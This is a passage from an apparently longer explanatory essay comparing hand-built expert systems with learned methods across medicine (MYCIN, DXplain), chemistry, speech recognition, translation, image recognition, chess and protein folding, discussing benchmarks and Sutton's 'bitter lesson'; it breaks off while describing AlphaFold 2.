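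Cycorp still sells Cyc. In 2016 it was working with banks, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc found from an old organisational chart. Two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that neighbours at work know each other. This is a good example of useful common sense, but it is only one example, and the seller supplied it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc has had a lukewarm reception elsewhere because it is a closed system. Outsiders have no series of test results showing whether it made fewer mistakes in 2023 than in 1995.

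### MYCIN and the arithmetic of uncertain rules

Expert systems had their best early test results in medicine. Their use there also exposed a mathematical problem with adding rules, because medical evidence is rarely conclusive. The strength of 0.6 in MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides* is a *certainty factor*, which runs from −1 for certainly false to +1 for certainly true, according to *Details of the Consultation System*.

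For evidence in favour of a conclusion, the certainty factor is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If P(h) is the probability of a diagnosis before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability after it, this share is

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Evidence that raises a probability from 20% to 68% removes 48 of the 80 points of doubt and would get a factor of 0.6. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as

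a + b × (1 − a)

If two rules have factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the first leaves 0.4 of the doubt and the second removes half of that. The combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

The formula works well when only a few rules bear on a question. Thirteen rules with a factor of only 0.3 each combine to 0.99, and MYCIN's designers noticed that enough weak evidence could bring every hypothesis close to certainty. They made the program ignore conclusions supported by 0.2 or less, which also spared physicians pointless questions. Two rules at 0.1 each combine to 0.19, so the program ignores their conclusion.

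The formula also assumes that each rule contributes separate evidence. Fever and a high white cell count are both signs of a serious infection, and patients who have one often have the other. If one rule uses fever and another uses the cell count, MYCIN counts much of the same evidence twice. The team wanted some overlap so the program would still work when a test result was missing. To limit the double counting, the team merged related rules and lowered factors by hand. Adding a rule could therefore require changes to existing ones, although the main attraction of rules was that people could write them one at a time.

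Certainty factors nevertheless became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model*. Shortliffe, who had written MYCIN and helped invent certainty factors, later recommended replacing them with belief networks in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, written with Heckerman. A belief network is a diagram of which facts influence which others, with probabilities attached, so it can account for the link between fever and white cells.

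### A program that beat the specialists and never reached the wards

In practice, MYCIN's approximations did little harm. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave MYCIN ten difficult meningitis cases and asked it to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student also prescribed for each case. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that one prescriber was a computer.

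The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists, 45% for the resident and 30% for the student. No human prescriber scored higher than MYCIN. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, while two of the specialists each failed once. Because the study had only ten cases and the best specialist scored 62.5%, it is better evidence that MYCIN equalled specialists than that it surpassed them.

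The team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and retired its knowledge base in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, including some information that the hospital's other computers could have supplied. Physicians couldn't enter what they thought was important until the program prompted them for it. Telephoning a colleague was quicker. The number of questions also rose as the knowledge base grew, which made MYCIN more tedious to use. People stopped working on MYCIN while it was still performing well, so its accuracy never reached a plateau.

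### From INTERNIST-I to DXplain

INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh from the early 1970s, was meant to cover all of general internal medicine, whereas MYCIN dealt with a small part of medicine. The physician Jack Myers and his colleagues wrote a profile of each disease that listed its possible findings. They scored each finding separately for how strongly it suggests the disease and for how often patients with the disease have it. By 1982 they had spent about 15 person-years on more than 500 diseases.

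That year Miller, Pople and Myers reported a test of the program in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 19 difficult cases that the journal had published, with 43 diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-I found 25. The physicians who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in the journal found 35. Miller and his colleagues concluded that the program was not yet reliable enough for clinical use. It couldn't reason about anatomy or how an illness develops over time, and adding more disease profiles would not have fixed that. Its knowledge base went into a simpler reference program, QMR, which was sold to physicians for some years.

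DXplain has lasted longer. Massachusetts General Hospital began developing it in the 1980s, and it now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings, linked by hundreds of thousands of data points. It ranks diseases by weighing the findings for and against each one, and a physician can click on any diagnosis to see the reasons for it. It contains fewer if-then chains than MYCIN, but its knowledge has the same source.

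*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with early-2024 versions of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5. The test used 36 difficult cases based on real patients, which had never been published and so were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The language models received the case descriptions. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three doctors marked the findings in each case, and two of the researchers translated the findings that at least two doctors had marked into DXplain's terms. None of these people knew the diagnoses. Each system then listed 25 possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted how often the list included the right one.

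| System | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 26 of 36 (72%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| GPT-4 | 23 of 36 (64%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 21 of 36 (58%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |

The hospital announced the result as *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI*. The study's conclusions are more cautious, because none of the differences was statistically significant. When laboratory results were included, DXplain beat GPT-4 by three cases. The researchers work in the laboratory that makes DXplain, but they deserve credit for using unpublished cases and listing their program's mistakes. One mistake came from a fact missing from a disease profile, and another from a weight that counted too heavily against a long illness.

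The systems made different mistakes. Counting every way the cases were entered, DXplain found the diagnosis at least once in 27 of the 36. The two language models found six that it missed, so the three systems together found 33. The researchers suggest using DXplain and language models to check each other. They have also had encouraging early results using a language model to translate patient notes into DXplain's vocabulary, which would remove most of the typing that made MYCIN unpopular.

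The study compares the systems at one moment and doesn't show whether DXplain had improved. The closest available comparison is a 1994 test by Berner and colleagues, also in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave 105 difficult cases to DXplain and three rivals, and the four systems made the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of them. DXplain's 72% thirty years later is only one point above the top of that range. Because the cases and scoring differed, the two results can't prove that DXplain levelled off, but they don't support the idea that it kept improving.

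Language models have changed much faster. No one appears to have published a repeat of the DXplain comparison with newer models, and the nearest studies give mixed results. In 2025 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system built around OpenAI's o3 model on 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. At its most accurate setting, it diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while practising physicians working without reference books or search engines diagnosed about 20%. Because the cases were published, some may have been in the model's training data.

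Another group at DXplain's own hospital system got a less favourable result for language models. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026) reports that the group tested 21 general-purpose models during 2025 on 29 standard cases, revealing each case in stages. Medical students marked the answers against a medical manual and found that the models often went wrong, especially in listing the possible diagnoses. TechTarget reports that GPT-5 was among the models tested. This test was stricter than DXplain's, which gave full credit for any list of 25 diagnoses with the right one near the top, and nobody gave DXplain the stricter test. The evidence so far suggests that language models drew roughly level with the 40-year-old expert system in early 2024. It is unclear whether the newest models have passed it, but a test on another 36 unpublished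 cases could largely settle that.

### Identifying molecules after DENDRAL

Chemistry allows a longer comparison, starting with DENDRAL, the first well-known expert system. Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others began it at Stanford in 1965. It worked out a molecule's structure from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, which an instrument records by breaking up many copies of the molecule and measuring the masses of the fragments. DENDRAL used chemists' rules about how molecules break to decide which structural pieces were likely. It then generated the structures that contained those pieces, predicted a spectrum for each and ranked the structures by how well their predicted spectra matched the measured one.

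DENDRAL needed its rules because the number of possible structures grows quickly with the number of atoms. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 different molecules, while 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319. Much of DENDRAL's knowledge was in ordinary program code, which its developers found slow to write and hard to change. This experience led the MYCIN team to put its medical knowledge in separate rules.

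The project also ran into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck early and tried to avoid it by learning rules from data. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, looked for patterns in the spectra of known molecules and proposed new rules for how molecules break apart. Its results appeared in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. So the oldest family of expert systems already relied partly on learning before the expert-systems boom began.

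Work on DENDRAL wound down in the early 1980s, and later methods for identifying molecules depend much more on data. Laboratories usually start by comparing a molecule's spectrum with a library of measured ones. If the molecule is not in the library, they can use CSI:FingerID, a widely used program that Dührkop and colleagues introduced in 2015. It first calculates which sequence of breaks in the molecule would best explain the fragments in the spectrum. Models trained on thousands of reference spectra then predict the molecule's structural features, and the program searches a database of known molecules for the best match. CSI:FingerID is a hybrid, and its first step resembles DENDRAL's approach. But it improves mainly through more spectra and better training, and no team of chemists keeps extending DENDRAL's rules.

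### Planning chemical syntheses

Synthesis planning is the best modern case for the sceptical argument. The early programs needed a lot of help from chemists. With LHASA, which grew out of Corey and Wipke's work at Harvard, a chemist drew the target molecule on a screen and the program suggested reactions that could produce it. The chemist chose one to pursue, and the process repeated. Writing the rules took years, and few chemists came to rely on such programs.

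Bartosz Grzybowski and his colleagues revived hand-written rules in the 2000s, with far more computing power and patience. Each rule in their program, Chematica, describes which bonds a reaction makes or breaks, which other groups of atoms would spoil it, which groups need temporary protection, and how the reaction affects the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement. An algorithm that learns from published reactions can easily miss these details, because chemists seldom publish reactions that failed. Chematica works backward from the target molecule, scoring the resulting molecules and reactions and following the best-scoring branches.

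In 2018 Klucznik and colleagues, a team led by Grzybowski, reported using Chematica to plan routes to eight molecules, most of them medically useful. All eight routes worked in the laboratory, and several gave better yields or cost less than existing ones. These targets were fairly simple. Two years later, in *Computational Planning of the Synthesis of Complex Natural Products*, the team moved on to natural products, the molecules that living things make, and chose complicated ones. Synthesis experts largely could not tell the program's routes from published human ones, and the team made three of the molecules by following the program's routes.

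Chematica improved decades after the expert-systems market collapsed. It went from simple targets to hard ones in two years, and laboratory experiments confirmed some of the results. The gain came partly from rules about strategy, which let the program accept an unpromising step that makes the next one much easier. In 2024, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, including Grzybowski, credited these two-step combinations with the biggest gain in their planner. But according to the 2020 paper, AI routines based on data also contributed, so by then the program was not a pure expert system. Its developers also have a commercial interest, since the German company Merck KGaA bought Chematica in 2017 and sells it as Synthia.

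Neural planners appeared at about the same time. *Planning Chemical Syntheses with Deep Neural Networks and Symbolic AI* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2018) describes a system that extracted reaction rules automatically from about 12 million published reactions. One neural network picked out promising rules for each molecule, another rejected reactions that were unlikely to work, and a search program explored the combinations. The system found routes for almost twice as many target molecules as an older search method and was thirty times faster. In a double-blind test, chemists on average rated its routes as highly as published ones. Most of the targets were much simpler than the natural products in the Chematica study, and the older method was not Chematica, so the result doesn't show which approach was better.

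Learned methods at least have a fixed test of a single step, in which the program is given the product of a reaction and must predict the starting materials. In 2017, Liu, Ramsundar and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 reactions from US patents, and its first answer was right about 37% of the time. On reactions from the same collection, RSGPT (2025) has a reported accuracy of 63%, which is about two-fifths less error in eight years. The highest achievable score is well below 100%, because chemists can often make a molecule in several ways and the test accepts only the recorded one. RSGPT also depends partly on rules, since its developers first trained it on about ten billion artificial reactions generated from templates of real ones.

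Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues could accept these figures and still say that planners trained on reaction examples had stagnated. A planner that chooses well 90% of the time at each step has only about a 12% chance of choosing well 20 times in a row, so progress on single reactions may hardly show in long routes. Their remedy was to add expert knowledge, and their evidence for it is strong but limited in scope. Their forecast that learned planners would need decades to get the missing data already looks doubtful, because in 2026 SynthEx, the planner built from language models, met a standard close to the one Chematica met in 2020. Chematica still has the better laboratory record. The evidence still lacks a blind test in which chemists give Synthia and the newest learned planners the same unpublished targets and then try the routes.

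### The systems that dropped out of view

Synthia and DXplain are easy to study because they survived, but most expert systems did not. Near the height of the boom, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) wrote in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* that their program for preparing the telescope's observations was one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation. They may have exaggerated, but they worked in the field and had no reason to belittle it.

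The expert systems that survived can appear to have improved steadily even if expert systems as a whole did not. Suppose every project has an even chance each year of improving or disappointing, and its sponsors close it the first time it disappoints. Out of 1,000 projects, about one will last ten years, and it will have improved every year. Anyone who studies only that project will conclude that the method improves reliably. Real sponsors are more patient, but they do stop funding programs that disappoint them, and people rarely publish later error rates for programs nobody uses. The same bias affects learned methods, whose failures are also easy to forget.

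Some successful expert systems also dropped out of public view. *Software Memories' AI memories* describes a small conference in 1984 where a man from United Airlines said that the company's in-house expert system for pricing flights was earning it more than $100 million a year. The airline didn't let anyone discuss the system in public again for a long time. The story rests on one person's memory, and its author at first assumed that the speaker had misspoken. But companies have good reason to keep profitable expert systems secret, so the public record probably omits some of the best ones, as well as most of the worst.

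## Where did learned methods overtake hand-built ones for good?

Speech recognition, image recognition and chess have better records of test scores than most expert systems, though the record for machine translation is somewhat less complete. In all four fields, people first wrote in knowledge by hand, and learned methods later took over some or all of the job.

### Speech recognition

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, recommended that speech recognisers use many more kinds of knowledge. The group listed six levels of knowledge, from the raw sound through phonemes (a language's distinct sounds) and words to meaning. Raj Reddy's students at Carnegie Mellon University had a system of this kind, Hearsay-I, working in 1972. Reddy writes in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that Hearsay's design split the job among semi-independent modules, each with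 its own area of expertise. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* explains that the students chose chess as the subject because its vocabulary and grammar are well defined.

Two years later James and Janet Baker, also at Carnegie Mellon, built Dragon around a single statistical model. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) treats speech as the audible result of a hidden sequence of states. Each state has some probability of leading to each of the others and some probability of producing each sound, and an algorithm estimates these numbers from recordings. Given a recording X, the recogniser searches for the words W that maximise

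P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor is how likely those words are to sound like the recording, and the second is how likely someone is to say them. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound nearly the same, so the choice between them depends on the second factor.

Linguists knew that no natural language is a Markov process, and AI researchers doubted that anything so simple could replace the upper levels of Newell's list. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM went ahead anyway. The group needed a great deal of English text to estimate the second factor. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, most of it came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had put into machine-readable form while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but each sentence took a mainframe all night. Jelinek joked that the system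 improved every time he fired a linguist. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research, and by the end of the decade ordinary computers could take usable dictation.

The usual measure of progress is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system inserts, misses or gets wrong, divided by the number spoken. The best-known test, Switchboard, consists of telephone conversations between strangers.

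| Year | Developer | Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | HMM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | HMM | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | HMM | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | Neural networks and HMM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | Neural networks and HMM | 5.8% |

The first four figures come from Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, and the last from Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. The early evaluations used different sets of calls, so those rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the errors of HMM systems fell by 55% in the five years to 2000 and by only 21% in the next four. Saon and colleagues describe 2004 as the height of the old technology.

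By 2010 some observers had given up on speech recognition improving. In Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, the programmer Jeff Atwood wrote that accuracy had been stuck at 80% since 2001 and that more data and computing power had made no difference. kmaclean (2010), in *Speech Recognition in the News*, quoted the writer Robert Fortner as saying that the approach had "hit a dead end". The 80% figure was too low even for 2004, but progress had slowed badly.

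*Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, also from 2010, found a cause. An HMM recogniser cuts speech into short slices and assumes that, within a given state, each slice is statistically independent of the others. Real speech violates this assumption. With data resampled and simulated to make the slices independent, the recogniser's errors almost disappeared. If the false assumption was causing many of the errors, more recordings alone were unlikely to fix them.

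Neural networks ended the slowdown in speech recognition. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft, and within months he and two graduate students had matched a system the company had been developing for more than ten years. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) then reported cutting the error rate on one set of phone calls by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

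The network replaced only the part of the system that matched sounds to HMM states. IBM's 2015 networks learned from the old system's output, which matched each slice of a recording to a state. Saon and colleagues suggest that the networks did better partly because they share what they learn across states. The old models gained nothing from more than about 10,000 states, probably because each state needed its own examples, while IBM's networks used 32,000.

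Speech recognition levelled off for several years, much as sceptics say learned methods do. But researchers then improved it again with another learned method rather than going back to linguists' rules.

The next apparent limit came partly from the test. Xiong and colleagues announced human parity in 2016 because their system had an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers on the same calls. IBM researchers hired their own transcribers and concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that machines had not yet reached parity. They called parity "a distant dream" for CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. By 2022 the Switchboard record was 4.3%. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct the answer key and repaired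 the scoring rules, which had counted some contractions twice, among other problems. The record system's error rate fell to 2.3%, so nearly half of its apparent mistakes had come from the test. The best human transcription service they tried had an error rate of 4.3%.

Even the corrected figure overstates the system's performance, because most of the speakers in the test also appear in its training data. Conversations among several people remain a central unsolved problem, according to *Who Spoke What When?* (2026).

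### Machine translation

After the ALPAC report, rule-based translation continued mainly outside American universities. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, founded Systran in 1968, and the European Commission adopted its program in 1976. In Canada, a program called Météo began translating weather bulletins in 1977. The job suited hand-written rules because forecasters use a small vocabulary and repeat the same patterns.

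General text was much harder. Haigh remembers a standard example from his student days, the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". The sentences look alike but have different grammar, and a program can parse both only if it contains the information that there are fruit flies but no time flies. Researchers could always find another such pair, and the program needed another fact for each one. Lenat set out to solve this problem with Cyc.

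In the late 1980s IBM's speech group reused the formula above to translate French into English without writing a French grammar. Given a French sentence F, its program looked for the English sentence E that maximised P(F | E) × P(E). It estimated P(F | E) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, and P(E) from English text alone.

In tests that the Pentagon's research agency ran in 1993, IBM's statistical program produced more fluent English than Systran's hand-built one but conveyed less of the meaning. Statistical translation overtook hand-built systems in practice only when far more translated text was available. In 2007 Google, which had relied on Systran for most languages, switched to its own statistical system.

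Translation, like speech, moved from rules to one learned method and then to a second, as neural networks replaced statistical systems. In 2016 Google introduced a neural network that took in a whole sentence and used *attention* to give most weight to the words that matter for the next word of the translation. Google reported about 60% fewer errors than with its statistical system, based on people's ratings of isolated simple sentences. Longer documents would have been a harder test.

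### Image recognition

Until 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs worked in two stages. People designed *features*, which are numerical descriptions of things like edges and textures. A learning algorithm then used the features to tell cats from cars. These older systems were hybrids, and the contest was over whether people or learning algorithms should design the features.

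The ImageNet competition tested this with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. A program could make five guesses per test photograph, and the error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. According to the organisers' figures, the best entry with hand-designed features had an error rate of 28% in 2010 and 26% in both 2011 and 2012. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%. By 2015 the winning network had reached 3.6%, and hand-designed features never regained the lead.

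AlexNet learned its features from the pixels. It was a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so it does not have to learn what a cat looks like separately for each position. It ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of the computing power it needed.

Within about seven years, neural networks had taken over speech recognition, image recognition and translation. Around the same time, they also won a competition to screen molecules for possible drugs. Each system needed its own training, so success carried over only in the weakest of the three senses, in that a general method worked again on new data. Even so, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that success does not spread.

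### Chess

Chess is the best of the four cases for hand-built methods. A traditional engine has two main parts. The *search* looks ahead through possible moves and replies, skipping lines of play that provably cannot change the choice. The *evaluation* scores the positions at the end of each line with a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature that chess experts thought important, such as material, pawn structure or king safety. IBM's Deep Blue, a program of this type, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that such engines then "continued to progress steadily" for two decades. This supports the claim that hand-built methods keep improving, at least if search programs count as hand-built.

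Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaZero, which replaced the hand-built evaluation with a neural network. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search uses these numbers to decide which lines to explore. AlphaZero began with random play and trained by playing against itself. After each game, an algorithm adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had preferred. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that training took about 44 million games, which 5,000 of Google's specialised chips produced in about nine hours.

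In a 100-game match in 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then among the strongest traditional engines, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Chess players convert such results into Elo points. A player who is d points stronger should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. AlphaZero's 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a longer match, with three hours per player for each game. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six, a score of 57% and a lead of only about 50 points. The engines ran on different kinds of hardware, so neither figure isolates the quality of the method. But AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its network must have been judging them far better.

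Stockfish's developers then borrowed the idea without copying the whole design. In August 2020 they added a small neural network called NNUE, which Japanese programmers had invented for shogi, a game similar to chess. NNUE is fast because a typical move changes only part of the board, so the engine recalculates only part of the network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test between the network and the hand-written evaluation, with both versions using the same kind of search. The network version won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a lead of 93 Elo points.

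For a while Stockfish used its neural network, NNUE, to evaluate fairly balanced positions and its quicker hand-written formula for lopsided ones. This arrangement gained about 20 points, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor, mainly because of NNUE, according to *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

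Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation from the code in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's own documentation, which *SF wiki exploration* reproduces. With that gap, the weaker side would expect to score about 19%. The gap had grown because people kept improving the networks and had largely stopped working on the old formula, so it isn't evidence that hand-written evaluation had reached a plateau. The networks have continued to improve. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

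In chess, learned evaluation overtook hand-written evaluation for good in 2020, but the same has not happened to search. Stockfish still relies on a search that people designed and have refined for years, so it remains a hybrid. Leela Chess Zero, a more purely learned open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was the losing finalist in most of the major tournaments before Stockfish 16 came out in 2023, which is evidence that learning has not made hand-built methods obsolete. Stockfish does depend on Leela, however, because Leela's self-play games and networks have helped to train Stockfish's evaluation.

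### The "bitter lesson"

Three of these fields, speech, vision and chess, are among the main examples in Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, along with the board game Go. Sutton's argument rests on four observations about AI's past:

1. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run it levels off and even holds back further progress.
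4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that puts more computation to work through search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. He argues that a method that can use more computation will eventually overtake one that can't, even if it starts out behind. He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery and leave the discoveries to the machine. On his account, hand-built methods are the ones that plateau, which is almost the reverse of the sceptical argument.

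Speech, translation and vision fit the fourth observation well. In each field, a method that could make better use of data and computing power replaced hand-written rules or features. The third observation has good support in vision, where the best hand-designed entries made no progress between 2011 and 2012, though two years is a short time.

Chess is a less clear case. Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for massive search over human understanding, while DeepMind wrote in 2018 that engines like it relied on thousands of handcrafted rules and heuristics. Both descriptions are fair, because Deep Blue combined a vast search with a hand-written evaluation. That makes it a poor example of learning beating human expertise. Traditional engines also kept improving in the twenty years after 1997. Stockfish's developers still successfully add human ideas. Version 18 gave the engine's neural network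 extra inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed some of these and added others describing pairs of pawns.

The HMM slowdown raises another problem for Sutton's argument. HMMs were already a learned method, but extra computing power improved them little in the 2000s. People had to develop a better kind of model before more computation helped again. Sutton presents HMMs and neural networks as successive steps towards less human knowledge and more computation. He can be right about that direction over fifty years, and his lesson can still be of little use for predicting the next ten.

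The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related objection within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that successful networks contain a great deal of human design. A convolutional network works well on photographs because people built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need vastly more computation. Sutton mentions convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" as parts of modern vision systems, yet includes symmetries among the things researchers should not build in.

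One reply is that built-in knowledge tends to shrink. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, made use of the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero didn't use these symmetries and still played slightly better. Other details had changed too, so the comparison doesn't show that the symmetries were useless. AlphaZero also kept its convolutional design, although Silver and colleagues thought this suited chess less well than Go, because a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns only go forward.

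In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested an image-recognition network with much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks have. When they trained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs alone, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they first trained it on up to 300 million, it matched or beat the convolutional networks. These results support both Brooks's claim that built-in knowledge helps and Sutton's that enough data can replace it.

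The remaining question is how many fields have enough data. In *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Max Welling argued that a method needs little human knowledge when data are plentiful, but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when they are scarce. Games are unusual because their rules amount to a perfect simulator, so a program can generate any number of games and score each one exactly. AlphaZero produced its 44 million games in a working day, while AlphaFold 2 had about 170,000 protein structures to learn from, each determined by laboratory work.

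Linguists' knowledge can still help speech recognition when recordings are scarce. IBM's 2015 networks trained on nearly 2,000 hours of English calls. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) describes an experiment with only 20 hours of Tatar, a language spoken mainly in Russia. One system passed the output of a speech network to a language model through a learned connection and got 33.58% of words wrong. Another converted the speech into phonemes first and got 17.44% wrong. Both systems were learned, but the second used a category linguists had supplied, the kind of knowledge Jelinek had been glad to do without. The comparison may favour phonemes somewhat, because the speech network in both systems had originally trained on them.

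Sutton's defenders can answer that a shortage of data need not last. English speech recognition was once short of data, until IBM found its legal documents and American agencies paid for thousands of hours of recorded calls. Sutton's claim is also explicitly about the long run, so hand-built knowledge that helps today does not refute it. But without a deadline, any surviving hand-built part, such as Stockfish's search, can be called temporary, which makes the claim hard to test. In a science without an exact simulator, someone also still has to run experiments to get more data, and those don't get cheaper just because computer chips do.

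## Why did deep learning succeed on proteins and not, at first, on RNA?

Comparing proteins with RNA is an unusually fair way to test whether a machine-learning method carries over to a similar problem. Both are chain molecules whose folded shape largely determines what they do. The same public archive, the Protein Data Bank, holds known structures of both, and CASP, a blind test of structure prediction, has covered both since 2022. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, transformed protein structure prediction in 2020, but in 2024 it still had no clear advantage over older methods for RNA.

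### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP stands for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental results. They may not compete in the category they judge (CASP, 2026). Some competitors are "servers", programs that must work without human help, usually within about three days. "Human" groups have more time and can read the literature and overrule their software.

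AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in the hardest category on GDT_TS, the main score for proteins. To calculate the score, a program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can, then finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. The score is the average of these four percentages, so a prediction with 55%, 75%, 90% and 100% scores 80. The 8-ångström limit gives credit for a roughly correct shape, while the 1-ångström limit rewards detail. Even unrelated structures score about 20, because some atoms end up close together by chance.

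### The slow years

In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A physics-based simulator avoids this search by following the forces between atoms, but it has to advance time in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. One millisecond of folding takes roughly a trillion steps. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of twelve proteins on a supercomputer built for the purpose, and the largest had only 80 amino acids.

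Most CASP competitors took shortcuts. If a related protein had a known structure, they used it as a *template*, copying its shape and adjusting it where the two proteins differed. If not, they could turn to programs like Rosetta, from David Baker's group at the University of Washington. Rosetta pieced together short fragments of known structures and kept the arrangements with the best energy scores. People had designed the terms of that score from physics and from statistics on known proteins. These methods improved slowly.

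Faster progress came from comparing related sequences, and it began before deep learning. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein unless the other charge reverses too, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. One measure of this is their mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

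where p(a, b) is the share of related sequences with amino acid a at one position and b at the other. If half the sequences have plus and minus and half have minus and plus, each combination is twice as common as chance would make it, and I is 1 bit. If the positions vary independently, it is 0.

Positions that change together are often neighbours in the folded protein, even when they are far apart in the chain. But if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. Around 2011 several groups found statistical methods that could separate direct from indirect correlations, given enough related sequences. Neural networks soon did this better. In 2018 DeepMind's first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids and scored nearly 60 in CASP's hardest category.

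### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 replaced most of this pipeline with one network, which goes from sequences to coordinates:

1. Ordinary search programs look through genetic databases for related sequences and line them up, position by position. They also look for templates.
2. The network sets up two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and holds the current estimate of how the two are placed relative to each other.
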